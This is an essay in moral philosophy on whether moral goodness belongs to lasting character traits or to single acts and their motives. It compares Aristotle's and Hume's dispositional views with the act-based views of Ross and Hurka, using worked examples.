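# Character or chosen action: which determines moral goodness

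## The difference between a right act, a good motive and a good person

People judge one another morally for what they do and what they are like, and moral philosophers disagree about which kind of judgement is basic. Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, placed moral goodness in lasting traits such as courage and generosity, and most philosophers who now write about virtue follow him. W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who published his main books on ethics in the 1930s, started instead from single acts and the desires and feelings behind them, and explained good character in terms of these. The dispute bears on what parents should try to teach and whether a court should consider an offender's character as well as the offence. Psychologists can contribute by testing how consistently people behave in different situations.

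### One act, four questions

In *Moral Goodness*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives, Ross describes a candidate for Parliament who pays a debt he owes to a poor and deserving constituent. Someone who hears of this and says "good" could mean that the act was right, that it was virtuous, that the candidate is a good person, or that he deserves credit.

Paying the debt was right. A right act is one that morality permits or requires, whatever the motive, and a debtor ought to pay such a creditor. A virtuous act is good because of its motive. Ross judged the payment morally neutral if the candidate made it merely to escape discredit in the constituency, and bad, though still right, if he made it to tempt the creditor into some extravagance the creditor could not afford.

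A good motive can also lead to a wrong act. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, Thomas Hurka (2010) compared two prosecutors. One pursues a criminal out of personal malice but acts rightly because the prosecution prevents further crimes. The other acts on good evidence and wants to protect the public, but convicts an innocent man.

Some philosophers don't accept this gap. Michael Slote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains, defines right acts by their good motives. He then has trouble saying, as most people would, that the malicious prosecutor did the right thing for the wrong reason. Still, right acts and good motives tend to go together, and Ross and Hurka explain this in much the same way: a person who cares about everything that matters in a situation, in due proportion, will choose the right act unless mistaken about the facts.

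John Stuart Mill distinguished the rightness of an act from its motive in *What Utilitarianism Is*. He wrote that someone who saves a drowning man does right whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment, and that the motive bears on the worth of the rescuer. A critic raised the case of a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied in a footnote to *Utilitarianism* that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in intention (what he wills to do) and not only in motive (the feeling that makes him will it). The tyrant's rescue is the first step of a longer and far worse act. Mill evaluates only acts and agents, and he treats motive as part of evaluating the agent. His scheme therefore does not clearly account for a good motive in someone who is not otherwise a good person, and much of the later dispute concerns this case.

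Whether the candidate is a good person depends on much more than one payment. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, an honest person tells the truth, but she also prefers honest friends, dislikes deceit, and is not amused by certain stories of successful trickery. It would be reckless to attribute so broad a trait to anyone because of a single act. A person can also be bad, and deserve blame for it, without doing anything wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes a man who would abuse children if he thought he could get away with it, and who holds back only because there is a police station across the street.

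Philosophers use "moral worth" for the credit a person deserves for doing a right act, and Horst defines it this way in *Moral Worth and Skillful Action*. The usual test is whether the person did right by accident. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, imagine a professor who grants her students generous extensions during a pandemic because she wants good evaluations. She does the right thing, but the same wish could as easily have led her to inflate their grades, so most people would give her no credit. Credit also differs from praise. Rozeboom, in *The Motives for Moral Credit*, points out that an ordinary decent act can earn credit even if it is too mundane for praise, and that an extraordinarily difficult act can merit praise even if the person did it from the wrong motives.

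Whether people deserve credit for being good is a separate question from whether they deserve it for doing right. Zoë Johnson King, whom Tal and Tierney quote, compares two people who both act rightly, one with stronger moral concern than the other. In her view, the more concerned person has the more praiseworthy character but has not earned more praise for the act. Praising people for their character raises its own problem, because temperament and upbringing strongly shape character and nobody chooses either. Philosophers call this constitutive luck.

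### "She is generous" and "that was generous"

These questions are easy to confuse because virtue words apply to both persons and acts. "She is generous" describes a person and leads us to expect her to share again, while "That was generous" describes one act and may be true of someone no one would call generous. Hurka (2006), in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, calls the use for persons and traits "global" and the use for single acts, desires and feelings "local". Both uses normally concern motive. If a donor turns out to have given only to impress bystanders, people take back the word "generous", though they may still grant that the gift was right. A few virtue words can apply to an act without a good motive. For example, a shopkeeper who gives correct change does a just act even if he only wants to keep his customers.

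The two uses correspond to two kinds of thing, dispositions and occurrent states. A disposition, or trait, is a lasting tendency to act, feel and notice in certain ways. A person has it even when not exercising it, just as a dry sugar cube is still soluble (the Internet Encyclopedia's example). A kind woman is still kind in dreamless sleep, when she feels no pity. An occurrent state is a desire, feeling or thought present in someone at a particular moment, such as the pity a passer-by feels on seeing a man fall.

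Both sides of the debate agree that generous people tend to do generous things, but they disagree about whether to explain generous acts in terms of generous people or the reverse. Philosophers who hold the dispositional view first define generosity as a trait. They then count an act as generous only if it comes from that trait, or, in Aristotle's phrase, from "a firm and unchangeable character". Without the trait, the act is at best the sort of thing a generous person would do. David Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, similarly held that an action is virtuous only as a sign of some durable quality of mind. On the act-based view, which Hurka defends under the name "occurrent-state view", an act is generous because of the desire behind it at the time, and a generous person is someone disposed to have such desires and act on them.

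Both views risk circularity. Defenders of the dispositional view must say which traits are virtues without appealing to virtuous acts, while defenders of the act-based view must say which motives are good without appealing to virtuous traits. Ross did the latter by naming three good motives: the desire to do one's duty, the desire to bring something good into being, and the desire to give another being pleasure or spare it pain. Both views allow that virtuous traits tend to produce virtuous acts, but only the dispositional view requires every virtuous act to come from a virtuous trait.

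Both sides take virtue to be good in itself, so deciding which use of the word comes first usually also means deciding where the goodness lies. Luvisotto and Roessler, in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, doubt that either use has to come first. They think people assess agents and acts together, and that each judgement informs the other.

### Three things called character

"Character" sometimes means inborn temperament, such as being sunny or timid before anyone has taught you anything. Aristotle calls a good tendency of this kind natural virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a child who is moved to give, or to comfort people who are hurt. Such children are nice, but few people would call them morally admirable yet, and despite their good intentions they often fail to help because they do not know how.

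Character can also mean the traits a person has acquired through training and practice, which is mainly what Aristotle meant by it. The Internet Encyclopedia describes moral traits as stable and fairly predictive of behaviour. They allow exceptions, so one lie does not make an honest person dishonest. They can also change, though usually only with time and effort.

"Character" can also mean what a person values, which Luvisotto and Roessler call "evaluative orientation", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Gary Watson. On their account, a generous person is someone for whom other people's needs count as reasons to act, which takes more than believing that generosity is good. This generosity need not be consistent. A man may be generous to friends and stingy with strangers, or generous this year and less so the next, and his generosity can still be a real part of his outlook while it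 lasts.

"Character against choice" therefore covers several contrasts. If character means temperament, choice is what people do with what they were born with, and the dispute is largely about luck and credit. If it means trained traits, the distinction is less sharp, because earlier choices helped to build those traits, and the contrast is mostly between a long record and a single occasion. If it means a person's values, there may be no opposition at all, since choosing is one of the main ways people act on what they value. An argument that works for one of these contrasts may not work for the others.

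### Four people

Suppose that a woman falls ill at night and needs someone to drive her to hospital. Three of the following people live nearby.

- Ruth is kind by nature. She has been warm and helpful since childhood, without much training or reflection, and she drives the woman because she wants her to be well.
- Victor has cruel impulses. The woman's fear gives him some pleasure, and part of him would like to leave her where she is. He masters the impulse, as he usually does, and drives her because he thinks he ought to.
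- Ines is indifferent to other people nearly all the time. Tonight the woman's distress moves her, and she drives her out of real concern. She has never done such a thing before.
- Owen learned kindness as a boy and has a good understanding of what helps people. He has spent his adult life at a remote weather station, where nobody has ever needed him.

Ruth, Victor and Ines all do the right thing, and they do the same thing. Only the other questions separate them.

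Owen ranks highest on the dispositional view, at least in Aristotle's strict version, even though he was the only one who did nothing that night. Aristotle reserved the term full virtue for doing right with understanding and without contrary desires. Ruth has no contrary desires but lacks the understanding. Victor understands what he ought to do but has to fight himself to do it, so he has only self-control (continence). Ines has no relevant trait. None of the three drivers therefore performed a fully virtuous act. A looser version that required only some lasting good trait would count Ruth's act as virtuous but still exclude Ines's, although Ines's concern for the woman was as real as Ruth's.

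Victor's place is uncomfortable too, because he had the most to overcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia, following Philippa Foot, says that whether difficulty earns extra credit depends on what makes the good act hard. A woman in deep grief who still helps a visitor deserves special admiration because her difficulty comes from her circumstances, while Victor's comes from his own character. The distinction is fair, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks he did not choose his impulses and did choose to resist them.

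The act-based view gives Ines more credit. If her desire to help was the same in kind and strength as Ruth's, her act was just as good. This does not make her as good a person, since Ruth has had such desires all her life and Ines only for one evening. Some readers will still find it strange to rate the two acts equally when Ines will probably be indifferent again by morning.

Victor is a difficult case here too. Ross ranked the sense of duty above every other motive, including kindness, which seems to put Victor's act above Ruth's even though he enjoys the woman's fear. But Ross also judged an act by comparing all the agent's attractions and aversions with those an ideally good person would have, and Victor's act loses much of that advantage by this test. A defender of the act-based view has to weigh a good motive against a bad pleasure that the same person has at the same time, and it is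 not obvious what the overall judgment should be.

Owen is the hardest case. Hume had no doubts about such people. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", he wrote, even in a dungeon or a desert. But Aristotle noticed that a person can have a virtue while asleep, and concluded that a flourishing life consists mainly in exercising virtue. On that view, Owen may have the trait and still miss most of what makes it worth having. Ross argued that a selfish man and an unselfish man must differ in some actual way even when both are asleep, since otherwise nothing would explain why they behave differently when they wake. He counted the dormant trait as morally good, and called character a "larger and grander bearer of moral goodness" than any single act or desire. But he thought we can work out what an ideal character is only by first asking which desires and interests are good.

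Hurka gives dormant traits some value of their own, but typically less than he gives the desires and acts they produce. Owen's good wishes for people also have some value whenever he has them. He still ranks well below Ruth on this view, mainly because of where he lives.

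## The view that an act is virtuous only if it comes from a virtuous character

Most philosophers who hold the dispositional view take it from Aristotle, whose version gives choice a larger role than the contrast between character and chosen action suggests.

### A state concerned with choice

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle works out what a virtue is by elimination. He holds that everything in the soul is a passion, a faculty or a state of character. Passions are feelings such as anger, fear and pity, and faculties are our capacities to have them. He argues that a virtue cannot be a passion, because nobody praises or blames a man simply for feeling angry, only for feeling it in a certain way, and because we feel anger without choosing to. It cannot be a faculty either, since we have our faculties by nature and nobody is good merely for being able to feel pity. He concludes that virtues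 are states of character, by which he means standing well or badly towards the passions. Someone who tends to feel anger too violently or too weakly stands badly towards it.

The argument is brief, and a defender of the act-based view can resist it. A single fit of anger can also be felt "in a certain way", and people sometimes blame others for one ugly feeling.

Aristotle defines virtue as "a state of character concerned with choice" that aims at a mean between too much and too little, as a person of practical wisdom would judge it. The mean varies with the person and the occasion. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer won't order six for everybody, because six might be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Likewise, getting anger right means feeling the right amount of it, towards the right people, at the right time. Practical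 wisdom is the understanding that lets someone see what is right in each case. Without it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the boldness people call courage can help a desperado do far more wicked things than he could if he were timid.

"Choice" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English. Aristotle defines it as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". A person starts with an end he already wants and deliberates about how to achieve it. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. The person works backward from the end, step by step, until he reaches something he can do himself. If a step is impossible, such as when it requires money he cannot get, he drops the plan. Otherwise he comes to want to do the thing within his power because of the reasoning that led to it, and this desire is his choice.

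Choice resembles wishing, opinion, appetite and voluntary action, but it differs from each. We can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win, but we cannot choose either. Choice differs from opinion because it is good or bad rather than true or false. Someone who gives in to temptation acts from appetite against their own choice, while a self-controlled person sticks to their choice despite appetite. Children and animals act voluntarily without choosing, and so do adults who act on the spur of the moment.

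Aristotle holds that we can judge character better from choices than from actions. A choice includes the agent's purpose as well as the deed. If two people each hand in a lost purse, one because it belongs to somebody else and the other because the owner is watching, they do the same thing but make different choices.

On this account, a person's character includes how she chooses. To be generous is, in large part, to be disposed to choose certain acts for certain reasons, and someone who regularly chose otherwise would not have the trait, though Aristotle denies that one good choice is enough by itself. Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, find a similar idea in the modern philosophers Rosalind Hursthouse and Julia Annas, who hold that a virtue shapes how a person reasons about what to do as well as what she does and feels.

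Unpremeditated acts cause Aristotle some trouble. If Ines drove her neighbour to hospital without stopping to think, she did not choose to do it in his sense. But a brave soldier who reacts at once to an ambush does not deliberate either, and Aristotle thinks sudden dangers reveal courage better than foreseen ones because they leave no time to calculate. He therefore has to let the soldier's settled state of character, which Ines lacks, take the place of deliberation.

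### What it takes to act virtuously

Aristotle gives his conditions for acting virtuously in answer to a puzzle about his claim that people become just by doing just acts. Anyone who does just acts would seem to be just already, as anyone who writes grammatically would seem to know grammar. Aristotle replies that a person can write a correct sentence by luck, or because someone told him what to put. He adds that virtue takes more than skill does. The product of a craft can be good whatever the craftsman was thinking, but an act with all the right outward features is done justly only if the agent knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and settled character.

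The requirement of knowledge rules out accidents. A man who gives away a Vermeer he believes to be worthless does not show the generosity of someone who knowingly gives one away. Aristotle thinks knowledge matters little for virtue compared with motive and character, which he considers all-important.

Someone can choose an act for its own sake and still care about its results. Price (2012) explains how in *Aristotle on virtue*, a reply to Hurka, using a story from Plato's *Symposium*. Socrates walks calmly away from a lost battle with his companion Laches, looking around him and making it plain that he will fight anyone who touches them. His external goal is to save two lives. If he had no such goal and sought out danger merely to display his calm, he would be a show-off. But he may also have the internal goal of acting bravely and well. In Price's reading, Socrates runs the risk in order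 to save the lives, and he does all of this as his way of acting well. By contrast, a soldier who helps his comrades at the risk of his life, but sees no value in doing so and regards it as a fatal chore, does what courage requires without doing it courageously.

This may make Socrates sound more interested in his own nobility than in Laches. Price answers that Socrates need not value Laches's life less than his own good conduct, because in this case acting well consists in saving Laches. But Price concedes that Aristotle never clearly explains what makes such acts noble, so the answer is incomplete.

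Aristotle differs from the act-based view in requiring a firm character, and he says surprisingly little to defend that requirement. One can build an argument from his remarks on grammar. Someone who writes a correct sentence by luck deserves no credit as a grammarian, and someone whose kindness depends on a passing mood seems lucky in a similar way. But Ines acted from real concern, while the lucky writer had no knowledge of grammar to draw on. A firm character would have made her more likely to help again, but it is not obvious why that should affect the goodness of what she did this time.

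Aristotle also uses these words less strictly than his followers sometimes do. He calls an act just when it is the sort of thing a just man would do, and he uses "justly" only for the way a just man does it. Learners can therefore do just acts before they are just, as they must for practice to form their character. In these terms, Ines did a kind act but did not do it as a kind person does.

### Hume's argument from signs

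Hume reached a similar conclusion from the way people praise and blame one another, without relying on any theory of deliberation. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that when we praise an action, we care only about the motive that produced it: "The external performance has no merit." We cannot observe motives directly, so we treat actions as signs of them. As evidence, he points out that if we blame a man for failing to help, we take back the blame when we learn that he strongly wanted to but something prevented him. We then think as well of him as if he had helped.

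Hume moved from motives to lasting qualities in *The same subject continu'd*, another section of the *Treatise*. He observed that hatred and anger are always directed at a person, and that an action can make us angry with someone only if something connects it with her. But actions are "temporary and perishing", so if one came from nothing durable in her, we would have nothing left to hold against her. She would not be responsible for it even if it broke every rule of morality. Hume concluded that when we ask where moral judgements come from, we should never consider a single action, only the quality or character it came from.

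Hume supported this with familiar facts. We don't blame people for harm they do in ignorance or by chance. We blame them less for what they do in haste than for what they do after thinking about it. Hume thought this was because a hasty temper operates only now and then and does not affect the whole character. And we forgive people who repent, especially if they visibly reform.

Someone who thinks that only present motives matter can explain most of this equally well. A driver who unknowingly runs over a cat has no cruel motive, so we can tell that she was not cruel without a theory about her character. A person who lashes out in haste may never have fully meant the harm. Repentance gives Hume more support, but mainly for judgments of people rather than of acts. He wrote that wicked acts "cease to be criminal" once the principles behind them have changed. This is hard to accept, because a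 theft was still dishonest even if the thief has since become an honest man.

The weak point is the step from "something in her mind" to "something lasting in her mind". A spiteful wish that lasts ten minutes is still hers, and it seems enough to connect her with her spiteful act.

Chamberlain (2026), in *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and "Durable Principles of the Mind"*, argues that Hume did not hold this view. He takes Hume's "durable principles" to be sequences of connected thoughts and feelings, rather than character traits as most readers assume. These sequences may last only a few minutes and are durable only compared with actions. Part of his case concerns Hume's opponents, who believed that free actions have no causes. Hume told them that either actions come from something durable in the person or nobody is responsible for them. If "durable" had meant a character trait, they could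 easily have replied that short-lived motives cause actions. Chamberlain also notes that when Hume listed the facts that might constitute the vice in a wilful murder, he included passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no traits. On this reading, a benevolent desire is a virtue while it lasts, even in someone otherwise utterly selfish, and Hume's view is closer to Hurka's than to Aristotle's.

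The text does not clearly settle the matter. Hume also wrote that durable principles "extend over the whole conduct, and enter into the personal character", which does not fit a feeling that lasts a few minutes very well. Still, Chamberlain's point about the opponents is a good one, and it makes Hume's support for the dispositional view doubtful.

### From virtuous acts to right acts

Aristotle and Hume mainly used character to explain what makes acts virtuous, but some modern philosophers also use it to explain which acts are right. The most influential version is Hursthouse's, from her book *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action* (Kawall, 2014) reports that, on her view, an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the same situation. The word "characteristically" excludes what a virtuous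 person does out of character when drugged or exhausted. Hursthouse makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, such as when a parent must pick one of her children to live or see all of them killed. Even if a virtuous parent makes the right decision, her act may be too terrible to call right.

The formula resembles Aristotle's remark that just acts are those a just man would do, and it does not require the person acting to be virtuous. This gives Hursthouse an advantage over Slote, who requires a right act to have a good motive. Kawall discusses a cruel man who wants to harm an innocent person and holds back only because he fears the consequences. The man is incapable of any better motive, so on Slote's theory nothing he can do is even permissible. Hursthouse can say he does the right thing by holding back, at least in a loose sense, since a virtuous person would not harm the innocent person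 either.

Critics object that the formula is little use to people who are not virtuous, because they may have no idea what a virtuous person would do. Hursthouse answers that they can ask someone who is, and that they already know more than the critics suppose. Each virtue yields an instruction, such as "be honest", and each vice a prohibition, such as "don't be cruel". She calls these "v-rules", and most adults can follow them in ordinary cases even if they struggle in hard ones.

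Hurka objects that on Hursthouse's view anyone who acts from a virtuous motive acts rightly, so she could not say that the public-spirited prosecutor who convicts an innocent man on good evidence does wrong. A defender might count the man's innocence among the circumstances and say that a virtuous prosecutor who knew of it would have stopped. But then the model for right action is someone who has all the relevant facts as well as all the virtues, and it is unclear how far her character, rather than her knowledge, determines which act is right.

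### What people with faults should do

Robert Johnson raised a different problem in 2003. He imagined a man who constantly tells small lies about places he has been and people he has met, and who wants to stop. After consulting a therapist, the man starts writing down every lie he tells. When he feels tempted to lie, he asks himself whom the lie would protect and what would happen if he told the truth. This seems to be just what he ought to do. But a virtuous person would not characteristically keep a notebook of her lies, because she does not habitually lie. Hursthouse's formula therefore seems to imply that the man is not acting rightly.

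Similarly, someone who cannot tell what to do may be right to ask a wiser friend, although a person with full practical wisdom could work it out alone. In other cases, copying the virtuous would do harm. A man who forgets errands should not offer to collect his neighbour's medicine, even though a reliable man would offer.

Hursthouse had considered a similar case, in which a man has persuaded two women to bear a child of his by promising each of them marriage. She says that if abandoning the first woman would be worse, marrying her is the right decision, but that he does not act rightly in marrying her, because he should feel ashamed of himself, not proud. This is awkward because she also explains a right decision as the one a virtuous agent would make, and no virtuous agent could be in his position. Her view also seems harsh on Johnson's liar, who has some reason to be proud of his notebook.

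Kawall traces part of the difficulty to the word "right". Hursthouse often uses it to mean something more like an excellent act, one that deserves praise and that a person can take pride in, rather than whatever morality permits or requires. Daniel Russell proposes limiting the account to excellent acts, and a defender could then say that the notebook, however sensible, falls outside it. But the liar wants to know what he ought to do, and he can no longer learn that from the limited account. Kawall recommends that virtue ethicists give two separate accounts, one of excellent acts and one of acts that are permissible or required.

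Valerie Tiberius revised the formula instead. She counts an act as right if it accords with the reasons that would guide a virtuous person. A virtuous person cares about honesty and about maintaining her own character, and the liar has the same reasons for keeping his notebook. One may doubt whether a fully virtuous person could ever have reason to improve. More seriously, if the reasons make the act right, there seems to be no need to mention the virtuous person. Tiberius answers that people without the virtues cannot always grasp the reasons. That would make the virtuous person a good judge of what is right, which is a smaller role than she seemed to have in Hursthouse's formula.

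Another revision says that an act is right if a virtuous person would advise it. She would presumably tell the liar to keep the notebook and the forgetful man to stay out of the errand. But good advisers have reasons for their advice, so we can again ask whether the act is right because she would advise it or because of her reasons for doing so.

### The problem of circularity

Hume noticed a circle of this kind in motives. If an act is virtuous only because of its motive, the original motive cannot be the wish to act virtuously, because the act has no virtue without some other good motive. We blame a father who neglects his child for lacking natural affection, and that affection has to be good before anyone can feel a duty to act on it. Hume allowed that people sometimes act from duty alone. A man who feels no gratitude may do grateful things, partly in the hope of coming to feel it, but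 he is imitating a motive that other people have.

The same argument is also a problem for Aristotle's requirement that people choose just acts for their own sake. If an act became just only when someone chose it in this way, there would be no just act to choose. Aristotle avoids this by calling an act just when it is what a just person would do, no matter who does it or why. But he still needs to say what makes a person just without referring to just acts.

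Ramon Das made this objection to Hursthouse in 2003. As Kawall presents it, benevolence seems to be a virtue because it leads people to do right acts such as relieving suffering. But if we must know which acts are right before we can say which traits are virtues, we cannot define right acts as the ones virtuous people do.

Hursthouse replies that she never meant to derive every moral idea from virtue. She explains charity by appeal to what benefits human beings, which does not depend on a prior idea of right action. She can therefore agree with critics, including Copp and Sobel, who say that pulling a drowning man out of a river is right because it saves his life, not because a virtuous person would do it. But then virtuous people may only be guides to acts that are right for other reasons. Kawall thinks that Aristotle's theory is probably like this too, and that Hursthouse might not mind.

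Philosophers who want virtue to be fundamental have a harder task. Slote, for instance, thinks that the admirable person balances caring for those close to her with caring for people in general. Copp and Sobel ask how we can know which balance is admirable. We would not admire someone willing to kill innocent strangers to save a person she loved. But we know almost nothing else about her, so we seem to be judging her character by the act.

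Kawall (2009), in *In Defense of the Primacy of the Virtues*, replies that arguments of this sort concern how we find out who is virtuous, which may not settle whether character explains the virtue of acts or the reverse. Doctors often identify a disease by its symptoms, but the disease explains the symptoms. Similarly, we may learn that a man is in love from the flowers he sends, but being in love includes wanting to be with someone and delighting in her happiness, and is not a tendency to send flowers. We call certain acts loving because people in love commonly do them. Kawall suggests that honesty could be something like a love of truth. It is certainly more than a habit of telling everyone every truth one knows.

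This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that virtues are only tendencies to act, but Hurka agrees that they include desires and feelings. He says that these are good because they are fitting attitudes to things that are already good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. To keep virtue fundamental, Kawall denies that pleasure and pain are good or bad independently of how virtuous people respond to them. Many readers will find this hard to accept, since a child's toothache seems bad whether or not any virtuous person would care about it.

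Kawall also acknowledges a dilemma. If virtuous people respond to things consistently, the best explanation may be that they are responding to what is already good or right. If nothing like that guides them, their responses look arbitrary. A defender could attribute the consistency to the traits themselves, since compassionate people reliably mind suffering. The defender must still explain why compassion is a virtue and cruelty is not, because cruel people can be consistent too. Kawall allows for an explanation based on health or flourishing, provided it does not depend on what is right or good. But human flourishing seems hard to describe in enough detail under that restriction.

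In *Acts, agents, and the definition of virtue*, Sreenivasan defends a more modest position about how we identify virtuous traits and acts. We can recognise some kind acts without thinking about any kind person, but others only as characteristic expressions of kindness. Carrying an old man's shopping upstairs, for example, is plainly kind. Telling a friend her novel isn't ready can also be kind, but this is less obvious, and we may need to ask what a kind person would do. This account is not circular as long as the plain cases are enough to show us who the kind people are.

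Sreenivasan's position is easier to defend than Kawall's, and it still makes virtuous people indispensable for identifying some virtuous acts. But it concerns how we recognise kinds of act, and it does not imply that a particular act is good only if the person who did it has the trait. Someone could accept everything Sreenivasan argues and still rate Ines's act as highly as Ruth's.

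## The view that single acts and their motives carry moral goodness

Ross translated the *Nicomachean Ethics* into English but disagreed with Aristotle on this question. He would have judged Ines's act by her motive that night, and would not have thought it any less good because of her years of indifference.

### Ross's good motives

Ross identified three good motives: the desires to do one's duty, to bring about something good, and to please others or spare them pain. People have all of these desires at particular times. He defined a virtuous trait as a tendency to have such desires and to act on them. On this definition, bravery is a tendency towards brave acts, desires and feelings.

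In his lecture in the Gifford Archives, Ross argued that if a desire makes an act good, the same desire must be good when no act follows. A man on a riverbank who cannot swim may want to save a drowning child just as much as the woman who dives in. Feelings can also be good, since being glad that someone is happy is as good as wanting him to be happy. The name "act-based view" is therefore slightly misleading, because the goodness comes from the motive. As Orsi (2012) explains in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*, Ross denied that acts have any value in themselves apart from their motives and consequences.

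Ross listed fourteen motives and ranked all but two, which he thought too wicked for humans to have. The wish to make someone else a worse person ranks last, just below the wish to hurt someone. Wanting pleasure for oneself is usually neutral, so prudence is useful but not a virtue. Wanting to improve a person's character or mind is better than wanting to please them, and the sense of duty is best of all.

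Ross argues for putting duty first with the example of a man who thinks he ought to repay a creditor but would like to give the money to charity, which he does not think is his duty. Ross says the man acts better if he pays the debt. He infers that duty is also the better motive when the two do not conflict, because each motive is of the same kind in both cases. This is not very convincing, because a motive that should win a conflict need not be the better one when there is no conflict. Most people would prefer a parent to comfort a crying child out of affection rather than duty.

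Ross is more persuasive about mixed motives. Suppose two people return a lost wallet out of duty, and one of them also hopes for a reward. If her sense of duty alone would have made her return it, Ross thinks the hope takes nothing away from her act. If she would not have returned it without that hope, her act is less good than the other person's. Kant, on Ross's reading, missed this difference and held that a lower motive always reduces the worth of an act.

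However, a good motive is not always enough to make an act good. Ross describes an official who gives a job to a man he likes and ignores other candidates with much stronger claims. The official wishes them no harm, and wanting to help his friend is in itself a good motive. Ross still calls the act bad, because the injustice to the others would have deterred an ideally good man but did not deter the official. Otherwise, Ross argues, a completely selfish man who never wished anyone harm would be a very bad man who never did a bad deed.

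This makes Ross's view less purely act-based than it first appears. His standard is the desires and aversions an ideally good man would have. In the chapter on moral goodness in *The Right and the Good* (1930), he explained "morally good" as meaning either a certain sort of character or something suitably related to one. But Ross uses the ideal man only as a standard of comparison, so the official would have acted well if he had felt the right aversion on this occasion, whatever he was usually like.

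### Three examples and a gangster

Hurka defended this view in 2006 by appealing to what people ordinarily say. In his first example, you see someone kick a dog, evidently for the pleasure of hurting it. You would call the act vicious, without adding that it is vicious only if the person has a lasting tendency to do such things. In his second, a companion gives $20 to a homeless person, apparently out of concern for her, and you say "That was generous of you" without asking what your companion usually does. In the third, a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. A military committee would not refuse him a medal for bravery on the ground that the act might have been out of character, and Hurka thinks it would be obnoxious if it did.

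A defender of the dispositional view could reply that people do have traits in mind and treat a single striking act as enough evidence of one. Hurka answers that people would then withdraw their judgement on learning that the act was unusual. Instead, they say things like "That was uncharacteristically generous of you", which does not sound contradictory.

Luvisotto and Roessler reverse the committee example. Suppose the committee awarded the medal but added for the record that it was not implying that the soldier was a brave person, or even a brave soldier. This would be just as strange as withholding the medal. The soldier will presumably feel good about who he is as well as what he did. Their example suggests that praise for an act usually conveys something about the agent. It doesn't show that the agent needs a firm and unchangeable character, and they don't think he does. They defend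 a link between acts and character by using a looser sense of "character", so Hurka's objection to Aristotle's stricter requirement still stands.

Hurka's committee does not know what the soldier was usually like, but the philosopher Roger Crisp (2015) describes a case in which the person's bad character is known. Ronnie, a malicious gangster, once saves someone. Philosophers who use such cases accept that acting from a virtuous character is enough to deserve full praise, but they doubt that it is necessary. If Ronnie acted because he liked the idea of someone owing him a favour, he deserves little praise. If he acted from real concern, refusing him full praise for the rescue seems to count his other deeds against this one. People may still hesitate to praise a gangster, but perhaps only because it would sound like approval of the man.

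These examples are good evidence about how people use words such as "generous", though Hurka relies on his own sense of what people would say, which experiments can check. They are weaker evidence about what is good, because people could be speaking loosely or be mistaken.

### The same motive, with and without the trait

Hurka therefore also asks a moral question about two acts of helping, each done from an equally strong desire for the other person's good. If only one of those desires comes from a stable trait, is the act it motivates better in itself, or more deserving of praise?

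The comparison is fair only if we set aside some real advantages of the trait. Ruth will help many more people than Ines will, which makes her life better as a whole, and her kindness may have some value of its own. Neither concerns what Ruth did that night. Without them, Hurka sees "no reason whatever" to rate the in-character act higher. Luvisotto and Roessler make the same point with an analogy to baking. If a beginner follows a skilled baker's recipe exactly, with the same ingredients and oven, her cake should taste just as good.

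Hurka appeals to intuition here and gives no separate argument that the trait adds nothing. But he has identified exactly what the dispositional view must defend, which is that the trait adds something. As we saw, Aristotle said little to defend this claim.

In the most developed reply, Hursthouse argues that the comparison is unrealistic. Someone who has never helped before may be responding to something trivial, such as the look on a beggar's face, or acting on a whim that a modest contrary impulse would have overcome. His desire to help lacks depth, and deep desires come from stable traits.

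Hurka has two answers. The first is that stability and depth often go together, but either can occur without the other. A man may give up his seat on the bus every day for years from a very weak desire to be helpful, as long as his desire to sit is always weaker. A soldier who has always been timid may suddenly care enough about his comrades, simply because they are his comrades, to die for them.

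Hurka's second answer would work even if stability and depth always went together. Hursthouse's objection treats the trait as evidence that the desire is deep. If so, the depth of the desire makes the act good, and the trait matters only as a sign of that depth. The depth belongs to the moment of action, when the soldier wants his comrades to live more than he wants to live himself. Hurka replies that defining "depth" so that it requires a desire to last would assume the point in dispute.

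The second answer is stronger, and it is difficult for defenders of the dispositional view to meet. They must either name something the trait adds to the act besides a better motive, or argue, as some do, that having a motive of a certain kind and strength already involves having dispositions. Hursthouse is probably still right about many real cases. We rarely know how strong a stranger's desire was, and if Ines had turned back at the first red light, we would think less of the desire she started with.

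### Why a good motive is good

These judgements rest on a theory about what is good in itself. Hurka (2001) worked it out in *Virtue, vice and value*, and Ross had held an earlier version, as had the philosophers Franz Brentano, G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall. The theory starts with goods and evils that do not depend on virtue. Hurka uses pleasure and knowledge as the goods, and pain and false belief as the evils. He then adds that it is good to love a good thing for itself, which includes wanting it, pursuing it and taking pleasure in it. It is also good to hate an evil for itself. Loving an evil or hating a good is itself an evil, as in malice and envy.

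The rule applies to its own results, so if Ines's compassion is good, it is also good for Ruth to be glad that Ines felt it.

The strength of a person's concern also matters. Ideally, she cares about things in proportion to how good or bad they are, so a pain five times worse should distress her five times as much. A small shortfall makes her less than perfect, but a large one is a vice. Someone who gave her own good 30 percent too much weight would take nine units of good for herself over ten for another person, because her nine would count as 11.7. She would give up seven units for the other person's ten, because her seven would count as only 9.1. Hurka regards this as reasonably virtuous. Caring far more about her own mild pleasure than about other people's great happiness would make her selfish. Indifference can also be a vice. A soldier who liberates a concentration camp and feels no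 more distress than he would at a friend's hangnail is callous, even though distress is the right kind of response.

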